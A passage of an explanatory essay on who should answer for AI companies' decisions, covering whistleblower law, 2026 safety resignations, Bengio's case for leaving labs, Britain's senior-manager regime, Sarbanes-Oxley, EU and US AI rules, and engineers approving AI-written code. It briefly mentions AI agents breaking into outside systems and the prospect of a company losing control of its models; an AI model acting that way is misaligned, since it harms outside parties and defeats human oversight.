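OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is slightly broader, since staff can raise concerns about how the company implements the framework as well as about violations. They do so under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, which includes an anonymous hotline. Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a possible violation of the code, company policy or the law.

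OpenAI published its policy after a scandal. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving the company, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and so risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies to support open criticism, and not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have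 failed. Like De George, the signatories accepted that staff should use internal channels first, but they wanted to be free to go to the public until an adequate channel existed.

### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. The signatories of the 2024 letter feared things that were not yet illegal, so these laws gave them little protection.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It also protects reports that a developer has broken the Act, for example by not following its published safety framework. The largest developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send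 monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with their directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments narrowed the law's reach and weakened its safeguards. An engineer who trains models and reports a danger may have no protection under SB 53, although other California law would still cover a report of lawbreaking.

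Legal protection also depends on what the warning is about. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove, but probably not for concerns like hers, which fall well short of its definition of a catastrophe.

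SB 53 also limits whom an employee can tell, protecting reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not to journalists or charities. In October 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers who had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. SB 53 would not have protected such a disclosure. OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), but has not disclosed what they shared. De George might have approved if they were warning of a danger that managers had ignored, but the company was right to act if they were careless with security secrets.

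The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law, but protection for private-sector staff generally depends on the kind of wrongdoing they report, such as securities fraud. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would apply the federal-employee standard to AI employees. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. They consider it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face and warned the government.

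### The resignations of autumn 2026

In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes his view that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

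Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of the company's technology. The headline, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), calls him a whistleblower, but he published an opinion about the AI race rather than hidden documents, so this was closer to a resignation in protest.

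Huamani (2026) reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* that neither company immediately answered a request for comment. Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Two of its senior researchers publicly agreed with much of what Coxon wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on making AI systems behave as people intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Both still worked at Anthropic when they posted, which suggests that its staff can criticise more openly than the 2024 signatories could, though a junior tester might not feel as safe doing so.

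People close to the negotiations said Coxon's exit was the main reason three senators were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But Congress was also worried about recent incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

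David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that the company's culture was broken and that it moved from launch to launch too quickly to be careful. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wants AI companies to work with the rigour of nuclear plants. He mainly criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

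OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Days earlier, it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, so its procedures do sometimes stop a launch. But Robinson thinks the company needs to prevent failures it has not yet seen, and better test results for each model would not resolve that concern. His view deserves attention because he wrote the documents that were meant to show that OpenAI was careful.

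### The argument for leaving

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed deep learning, the method behind modern AI, published an appeal to staff at the frontier developers. Bengio (2026), in *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, argues roughly as follows:

1. The companies are building systems that nobody knows how to control, and no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable.
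2. Safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of shipping the next model.
3. Neither the companies' leaders nor governments will slow the race in time.
4. The fear that a rival company or China would get there first does not justify racing, because none of them is ready to build such systems safely.
5. People who care about safety can do better work elsewhere, for example at LawZero, the non-profit AI laboratory that Bengio founded.
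6. So staff who truly put safety first should leave.

The first premise is stronger than it needs to be. The argument only requires the present risk to be much too high, which several people inside the companies also believe.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Someone can accept that safety teams are not slowing the race enough and still think that these teams make a disaster less likely. If their work cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 12% to 10%, the remaining 10% is appalling, but the risk would be higher if they all left. A decision to resign should depend on the difference that the person makes, which can't be worked out from the overall level of danger.

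The fourth premise has a similar gap. Even if no company is ready, some may be much less ready than others, and then it matters who is ahead. But every company can tell itself that it is the careful one. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and built a company that presented itself as more concerned with safety. Five years later Coxon left Anthropic and accused it of racing. The founders' departure had added a competitor to the race, so the good people do by leaving depends heavily on where they go.

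Bengio has a stake in the fifth premise because he is recruiting for LawZero. He reports that the Canadian and German governments have committed more than $200 million to it, so it can pay people, though it can hardly employ everyone who might leave. Some can do useful work at other organisations. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, which independently assesses the risks of AI systems. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that the public will not support restraint while nobody outside the companies can see what they are doing.

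Bengio also asks staff to consider whether they should contribute at all to work that could end in catastrophe. Whether to take part is a separate question from whether leaving would change anything. The philosopher Bernard Williams made the same distinction with the example of George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. If only consequences mattered, George should accept, but Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves.

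### The case for staying

Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Their information matters most in an emergency. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. If everyone who worries about this leaves, nobody inside will recognise and report the danger. This is a good reason for some of them to stay, provided they are willing to speak up and the law protects them when they do.

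Staying also preserves influence. If the people most worried about safety leave first, as Hirschman would predict, the company loses its best internal critics. But Hirschman also described a danger in staying. Officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War mostly kept their posts, and their colleagues came to expect their objections and could discount them. Coxon saw something like this in the AI companies, where he thought people had accepted the race and decided to "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. A researcher who stays to have influence should be able to name a decision they changed.

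According to Benton, many safety researchers worry that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Suppose a researcher finds ten serious faults a year and a replacement would find eight. Staying then leads to only two more faults being found each year. If the researcher could move to an independent evaluator and find three a year that nobody else would have found, leaving would do more good.

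Being hard to replace gives a safety researcher a reason to stay, but it gives a researcher with rare skill at making models more powerful a reason to leave, because leaving would slow the company down. Coxon worked on training models, so the case for his leaving was stronger than it would be for a safety specialist. People who are easy to replace make little difference by staying or leaving, so George's kind of reason might fairly decide the matter for them.

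### Acting together

An employee who objects alone is easy to ignore or replace, but staff have more power together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recalls that the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and he did. Most of the old board then left. The staff had overruled the people who were supposed to oversee the company, so collective power does not always serve safety.

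*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, attributes the power of AI staff to their scarcity. One technologist estimated that perhaps 100 people knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The commentary suggests that staff could demand a seat on the board or a works council, an elected body that advises executives. But leaders still control the budgets, and staff may lose power if AI takes over more of the research, as the companies intend.

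Most technology workers have much less bargaining power than that. For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 Americans who had organised fellow workers at 28 workplaces, including engineers, product managers, customer support staff and union employees. They had organised to improve their working conditions and to protest against unethical practices. They said insecure jobs and divided workplaces made organising harder, but they were building communities that could support later campaigns.

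The sample cannot show how often organising works, because the researchers recruited through their contacts, social media, a conference and an online group for organisers. They mostly reached people already committed to it. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns. The team also left out some findings that employers could use against unions, which protects the workers but makes the account incomplete.

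American law adds obstacles. A union normally has to win a majority vote at each company separately. Foreign staff on H-1B visas may have to leave the country if they are dismissed. The law protects employees, but not managers, who act together over pay and conditions. It is less clear that it protects a protest purely about what the company sells. Sum and colleagues note that firings and other retaliation have become more common.

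Workers have sometimes changed a company's decision without a union. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract, but the military continued the project with other suppliers.

Staff at several companies can partly get round this problem by acting together. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused some training, partly in response to such concerns. Someone who signs a letter like this keeps their job, their access to information and their influence. They also weaken their employer's usual excuse that its rivals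 would carry on, because some of the other signatories work for those rivals.

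## Making a named person answerable by law or policy

When OpenAI defended its decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge user to the police, it did not name the person who made the decision. A law or company policy can prevent this by naming in advance the person who must answer for such decisions.

The most developed versions of this idea keep the company's fixed rules for testing and approval and make one person answerable for whether those rules exist and work. At the company selling the CV-screening tool, that person could leave the fairness tests to others but would have to show that the test instructions covered women over fifty, that a tester followed them and that somebody read the results. They would also be answerable for the mailbox of monthly figures that nobody opened.

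### Britain's regime for senior managers

British banks have worked under rules of this kind since March 2016. The parliamentary commission that criticised the banks' three lines of defence also found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Parliament and the regulators responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers, runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that watches over the soundness of banks and insurers. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes the main parts, which work like this:

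1. The regulators list the senior posts that the regime covers, such as chief executive, head of finance and head of operations. The list includes some outside directors, such as the chair of the board.
2. The firm checks that its candidate is fit for the post, and a regulator must approve the appointment.
3. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, a document that sets out what they answer for. The firm must also allocate certain responsibilities, such as its whistleblowing arrangements, to somebody on the list.
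4. The firm puts all this on a map of who manages what.
5. Each manager must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control and within the rules, and must also take reasonable steps when delegating.
6. If the firm breaks a rule, a regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but it has to show that they failed to do what someone in their position could reasonably be expected to do.

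Parliament planned to make managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began. A failure in a manager's area is therefore not enough for a penalty.

The case of Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, gives some idea of what "reasonable steps" means for technology. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not use their accounts. The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in 2023 for not making sure that the supplier running the platform was ready. He had a written assurance from the supplier, but parts of it described only what the supplier expected to happen. TSB paid £48.65 million in fines. A manager who buys a hiring model and accepts the seller's word that it is fair would be in a similar position.

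Firms must also certify every year that less senior staff who could cause serious damage are fit for their work, and nearly everyone must follow basic rules of conduct.

### What changed in the banks

In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said that the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The main weakness of this evidence is that the regulator was asking the firms it regulates whether its own rules worked, and the PRA admits that this calls for caution. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, also objects that the sample was less than a tenth of some 1,500 institutions, but this is a smaller problem, because about 120 firms chosen at random would give a fairly accurate picture of them all.

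The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, surveyed bank employees, who had less reason to flatter the regulator. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The regime may have caused only part of this modest improvement, because other reforms were under way and the group surveyed was growing.

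Few people faced formal consequences. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020, and most of the cases it had concluded by then involved older rules. Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, a number it called modest. With roughly 7,850 senior posts, that is one report for every 2,200 years of service. Either senior managers behaved very well, or firms were reluctant to report their own leaders. Firms cut the pay of responsible individuals after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the data do not show that the regime made such cuts more common.

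For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the industry about the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Some said that managers now took decisions more conscientiously and documented them better. Others described a "cover your back" mentality, in which managers called in lawyers and avoided risk. Interviewees disagreed about whether the small number of penalties meant that the regime had failed. The journal version of the study, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), concludes that weak enforcement matters mainly for the signal it sends. Hickman was less satisfied in an earlier paper, *Reforming Bank Culture* (2023), which found the regime sound in principle but lacking in practice.

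The early fear that the rules would deter people from senior posts has mostly faded. When the rules began, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that some bankers were avoiding such posts or playing down their own importance. Hickman and Brener's interviewees generally saw little effect on recruitment, and none confirmed the stories of candidates demanding "danger money".

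The effect seems strongest on the people the rules name. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports a trade association's survey of 60 senior managers at 25 banks, which found that the managers had become more cautious but found less evidence of change among other staff. In October 2026 the regulators proposed to end certification for about 139,000 people, while senior managers would keep their duty to take reasonable steps. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports the FCA's estimate that the changes would save firms £229.9 million a year, or 53% of the cost of complying, which puts the present cost at about £430 million a year. The FCA concedes that regulators may have less information as a result. The consultation runs until January 2027.

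### Applying the regime to AI

British regulators expect a senior manager who answers for a business area to answer for the AI used in it too, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *FCA and PRA AI update* (2024). They have not created a senior post for AI. The head of operations normally answers for a bank's technology, so the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects much of the responsibility for AI to fall to that person. It might then be unclear whether the head of lending, the head of operations or both answer for a lending model, and each might assume that the other is checking it. The firm can prevent this by specifying in both managers' statements of responsibilities who tests the model and who monitors it.

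It is harder to know how much checking is enough. In January 2026 a committee of MPs asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how well senior managers should understand the systems they oversee (Reuters, 2026). In July the FCA published the Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), the review found the regime generally robust where AI supports human decisions, but less certain as systems act more independently. CMS's *The Mills Review* describes the meaning of "reasonable steps" for senior managers as an open question.

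The FCA then published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October, covering governance and accountability among other subjects, to help firms apply the existing rules (LawFuel, 2026, *Law & AI*). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks they do little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week, 2026, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). In November the FCA added a page on AI agents, which Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) describes as a reminder that obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers.

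So a bank knows who must answer for an AI agent, but not exactly what that person must do to show they acted reasonably. If an agent settles 10,000 customer complaints a day, no manager can read them all, but staff could check a random sample of 300. If the agent gets 1% of cases wrong, the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake. But the agent might make mistakes only with customers whose English is poor. If they bring 2% of the complaints and the agent gets 10% of their cases wrong, it makes 20 wrong decisions a day. The sample will include only about six of these customers, and more often than not it will contain no mistakes. A manager who knew this and checked only a random sample would struggle to call that reasonable. Sampling extra cases from the groups most at risk would take little extra work.

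### Signing the accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The United States took a narrower approach to company accounts. After frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to personally sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report. The certificate must state that they have read the report, that as far as they know it contains no materially false statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances.

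The certificate also covers the procedure behind the figures. The two executives state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, that they have recently evaluated them, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious weakness. This makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody told them how the figures were produced. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to 10 years, or 20 if the act was wilful. If the company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, the two may also have to repay bonuses.

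The first big prosecution showed how hard it is to prove that an executive knew about a fraud. HealthSouth, an American hospital company, had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars, and all five people who had served as its chief financial officer pleaded guilty to fraud charges. Its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A civil court, where the standard of proof is lower, later ordered him to pay $2.9 billion.

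Research offers partial support for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies' use of accounting adjustments to improve their reported earnings grew until 2002 and then fell. But managers increasingly improved the figures in other ways, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These methods change the business itself, so the accounts remain accurate and executives can sign them honestly. The study cannot separate the effect of the signatures from that of the scandals or the rest of the Act. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that share prices hardly reacted when an order in the summer of 2002 made the leaders of large companies swear to their accounts.

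Checking the controls is expensive. A 2009 study by staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission put the average yearly cost at $2.33 million for companies that also needed an auditor's opinion on their controls, down from $2.87 million before the commission simplified the rules.

In a certificate of this kind, a chief executive could confirm that the company ran the tests its safety framework lists and reported the results accurately, but not that a model is safe, because there is no agreed method for determining that. The study by Cohen and colleagues suggests that managers would put most effort into whatever the certificate covered.

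### What AI rules require, and of whom

The main rules on AI ask companies to decide who is responsible, but seldom make that person liable.

| Rule | Who carries the duty | What it requires on responsibility inside the firm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 17 | The provider of a high-risk system | A written framework of who is responsible for what | Applies from 2 December 2027 to systems such as hiring tools |
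| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it | Separate roles for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of risk | Voluntary, in use since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish how internal governance puts the safety framework into practice | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework | Takes effect in January 2027 |
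| White House accord | Companies that sign it | Board-level oversight of safety | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |

Article 17 of the AI Act applies to the company in the hiring case because the Act treats recruitment software as high-risk. A provider, roughly the company that sells a system under its own name, must run a quality management system covering matters such as testing, data and accident reporting. This must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for all the other matters covered. The framework could say that the vice president answers for fairness tests. If it names the wrong person or nobody follows it, the company pays the fine, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it, and for AI built into products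 such as lifts and medical devices it starts in August 2028.

The EU's code of practice is more specific. For general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale, it divides responsibility for the risks among four roles. A board committee, for example, oversees how the company manages the risks. Executives own the risks that arise from their work, another executive who does not run the core business supports and monitors them, and an internal auditor or similar person checks whether the arrangements work. This is close to the three lines model. The company must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money and information. A written duty like this could protect an ethics office better than its title does.

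California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance for carrying it out. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the developer. New York's RAISE Act went slightly further when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It required each developer to designate senior personnel responsible for complying with its safety protocol, though the penalties still fell on the company. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the Act much closer to California's law, though the Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

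At the end of September 2026, leaders of several of the biggest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal risk controls, independent audits and board-level oversight of safety. The accounting firm EY reads it as a call for more active boards (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary, so the executives who signed it face no legal penalty if their companies do not keep the promises.

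Companies' voluntary statements are weak evidence of who takes responsibility for AI risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 risks from AI. Among the top 100, 32% acknowledged none. Companies whose role made them most responsible for a risk, in the judgement of 272 experts, were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. A company can manage a risk without mentioning it in public, and the study left out some leading developers because they had no listed shares. Still, a rule that lets companies choose which risks to take responsibility for will probably leave some risks with no one responsible.

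### Duties on legal entities at OpenAI

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. The section on who is responsible for risk names two companies but no individual. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53 in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the code of practice. Its directors oversee the risks there.

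The framework names some posts, but mostly for other purposes. The heads of preparedness and security, the general counsel and several other executives may propose changes to it. OpenAI's lawyers oversee the updates, and directors see the important ones. The framework does not say who decides whether to release a model. The company's other safety document, the Preparedness Framework, gives that decision to the chief executive or a delegate.

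The code makes the Irish directors responsible for oversight, but the framework gives them no explicit power to refuse a European launch. If the chief executive in San Francisco decided to release a model worldwide and the Irish directors thought the risk was too high for Europe, a determined board might use the directors' duties under Irish company law to resist. Writing the power into the framework would be simpler.

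There is good reason to put legal duties on companies, since they have money to pay fines, outlast their managers and can change their own procedures. Some philosophers also think a company can deserve blame in its own right. But if the law puts duties only on the company, a regulator who wants to know why it released a system has to accept whichever person the company sends.

### The argument that accountability should follow control

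If a company asks someone who had no power over a release to explain it, that person can only guess at other people's reasons, and they cannot make the next decision differently. Punishing them gives whoever made the decision no reason to change. The people who controlled the decision should therefore be accountable for it.

American food law already does something similar, in that company officers can be held personally responsible for violations. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, who had been fined $250 because rats had got into one of the company's warehouses. Park had not caused the problem and had told subordinates to deal with it. The Court held that an officer can be guilty if they had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and did not do so, but not if they were powerless to prevent it.

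Managers might try to escape such a rule by delegating every release and then saying that the decisions belonged to others. But choosing a delegate, setting their targets and deciding whether to look at their work are also forms of control. The British rules deal with this by requiring managers to take reasonable steps when they delegate.

The people with the most control over a release usually want it most, so making them accountable for it gives that role to the people least impartial about the decision. This can be a strength, because they most need a reason to hesitate, but only if someone else can question them and act on the answers. It therefore makes sense for the person who controls a release to answer for it to someone independent.

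### Four candidates for one release

In the hiring case, the vice president signed the release using authority the chief executive had delegated. Suppose the directors now want the holder of one permanent post to answer for releases like it.

| Candidate | Authority | Knowledge | Incentives | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team lead | Can delay the application, but cannot refuse the release | Sees the test results and knows how the team got them | Has a launch date to meet | Low, since the vice president decides their promotion |
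| Head of the ethics office | Depends on whether the office can advise, approve or veto | Sees the file, but not the daily work | Gains nothing from a launch, but may fear being unpopular | High only if product executives cannot dismiss them |
| Chief executive | Can stop the release, change the rules and hire more testers | Sees a summary, but can demand anything | Gains from growth and suffers from a scandal | Low towards the product, but answers to the board |
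| Board | Can overrule or dismiss the chief executive | Meets a few times a year and relies on executives | Cares about the company's value, and may have legal duties | High if most directors come from outside |

The team lead, the product manager who left the nine-point gap out of the summary, should certainly answer for that omission. But even if the team lead had reported the gap, the vice president could still have signed. Making team leads answerable for the release would also give them a strong reason to avoid finding problems, because each one would delay a launch they were judged on and add to their own blame.

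The head of the ethics office should answer for the quality of the review, but not for the release. If the office only gives advice, its head would answer for decisions that other people made against that advice. A head with a veto can stop a bad tool but cannot order better training data or move the launch date. Companies may like naming the head of the ethics office for the wrong reason, since it takes the blame away from the people who run the business.

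The chief executive has the most authority, and can fix the causes of a bad release as well as the release itself. The chief executive also has less excuse for ignorance than anyone else, because nobody in the company can refuse their request for figures. A frontier developer that releases a few major models a year can expect its chief executive to study each one. At a company with 40 releases a month, or about two every working day, the chief executive does not have time to do that. They can still answer for whether the procedure works, while the vice president answers for the individual tool.

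Directors are the most independent but know the least. If they approved every release, they would depend on documents written by the people they were supposed to check, and would later have to judge their own decisions. They are more useful receiving the explanation and acting on it. This fails if the chief executive chooses the directors, or if staff can force them out, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

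### When the named person is a scapegoat

The main objection to naming people is that companies will name the wrong ones. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system that they could barely control. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human.

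Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but a control room light had led them to think an open valve was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on an Air France flight over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made mistakes, but the airline and the manufacturer had designed a job in which the crew seldom flew the plane until something went wrong.

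Blaming the operator also leaves the fault in place. If the company in the hiring case dismisses the recruiter who "should have overridden the ranking", the tool will keep ranking women over fifty too low for the next recruiter.

Defenders of named accountability can reasonably reply that the British regime pushes blame upwards, because it names the people who design jobs, set budgets and choose suppliers. Abarca may have felt that he was being punished for other people's failures, but he answered for the part of the project he ran. The objection is much stronger against a company's own policies, which can make any employee the named person. Vincze (2026), in *Who's in control of your business?*, argues that every AI tool needs a named owner with the power to suspend it, and calls a reviewer without the time, training or authority to challenge the output "accountability theater". Vincze's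 company sells AI governance services, so he has a commercial interest in this advice, but the condition is sensible. The EU's AI Act similarly requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

### Engineers who approve code written by AI

AI companies now have many employees in something like the pilots' position. According to Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

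Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and now contributes 4,500. Someone who reads code carefully at 300 lines an hour would need 15 hours to check one day's output. The line counts and reading speed are invented, and some of the new code is probably routine. But unless engineers spent very little of their time on code in 2024, they cannot read everything closely now and must rely on automated tests and on other AI systems that review the code.

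If a serious fault gets through, the record will show that a human approved the change. An investigation that stops there would turn the engineer into a moral crumple zone. The engineer could have refused to approve that change, but could not have kept refusing code that arrived at this rate every day and still kept up with colleagues. The managers had more control, because they decided how much code each person should handle and which changes a human must read in full.

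Engineers are still responsible for some things. Unlike the crew of a falling aircraft, they can usually delay a decision, and they choose what to ask the model for and which warnings to ignore. It would be fair to blame an engineer who skipped a required test, or who claimed to have read a change to the security system without opening it. The head of engineering should answer for whether the review process catches faults at the volume the company has chosen. A company could make these responsibilities clear by recording what each approval means, for example "I read every line" or "the automated checks passed and I read the summary". The second is less reassuring, but if it is true, an investigator can use it to decide where to look.

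Companies may reply that AI reviewers find more faults than tired humans do, and in many cases they may be right. In those cases, the human signature adds little safety, and its main effect may be to provide someone to blame. The person who decided to trust the AI reviewers should be the one to defend that decision, with figures on what the reviewers miss.

### Personal liability for AI executives

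Regulators and courts could go beyond demanding an explanation and make executives pay damages or go to prison. Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded a company that sells hair-growth supplements and now invests in Anthropic and xAI, argues for this in Fortune. He writes that being legally responsible for what his customers took kept him awake at night, and that this was good (Tsetis, 2026, *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*).

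Tsetis argues that AI executives can make billions from a risky decision, while any penalty falls on the company as "just another line item". The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million. The law's strictest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so that fine is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest of them. Tsetis also thinks that leaders who may be personally liable will look for risks missing from the company's testing checklist and make sure that bad news reaches them early. He would hold leaders liable only if they knowingly release dangerous systems, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators.

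Personal liability could also keep bad news from reaching executives. If the law punishes only executives who knew about a danger, they are safest not knowing, and Scrushy's acquittal shows that ignorance can work as a defence. Safety staff might be told to raise concerns by phone instead of in writing. The British duty avoids this by requiring managers to take reasonable steps, since avoiding information is not a reasonable step. The drawback is the defensive behaviour that Hickman and Brener's interviewees described, though some extra caution might be welcome in frontier AI.

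The insurance that companies buy for their directors could keep executives from paying penalties themselves, but legislators can prevent this. The FCA's rules, for example, forbid a firm to pay an employee's fine or to insure anyone against one.

Proving an executive's responsibility is a more serious obstacle. If thousands of people die in an attack that a chatbot helped to plan, a court would have to decide whether the attackers would have succeeded anyway, and whether an executive should have foreseen the attack from test results that experts interpret differently. The case might take ten years. For the worst outcomes, such as losing control of an AI system, punishment would be useless, and the threat of it adds little deterrence for someone who already expects to die in the disaster.

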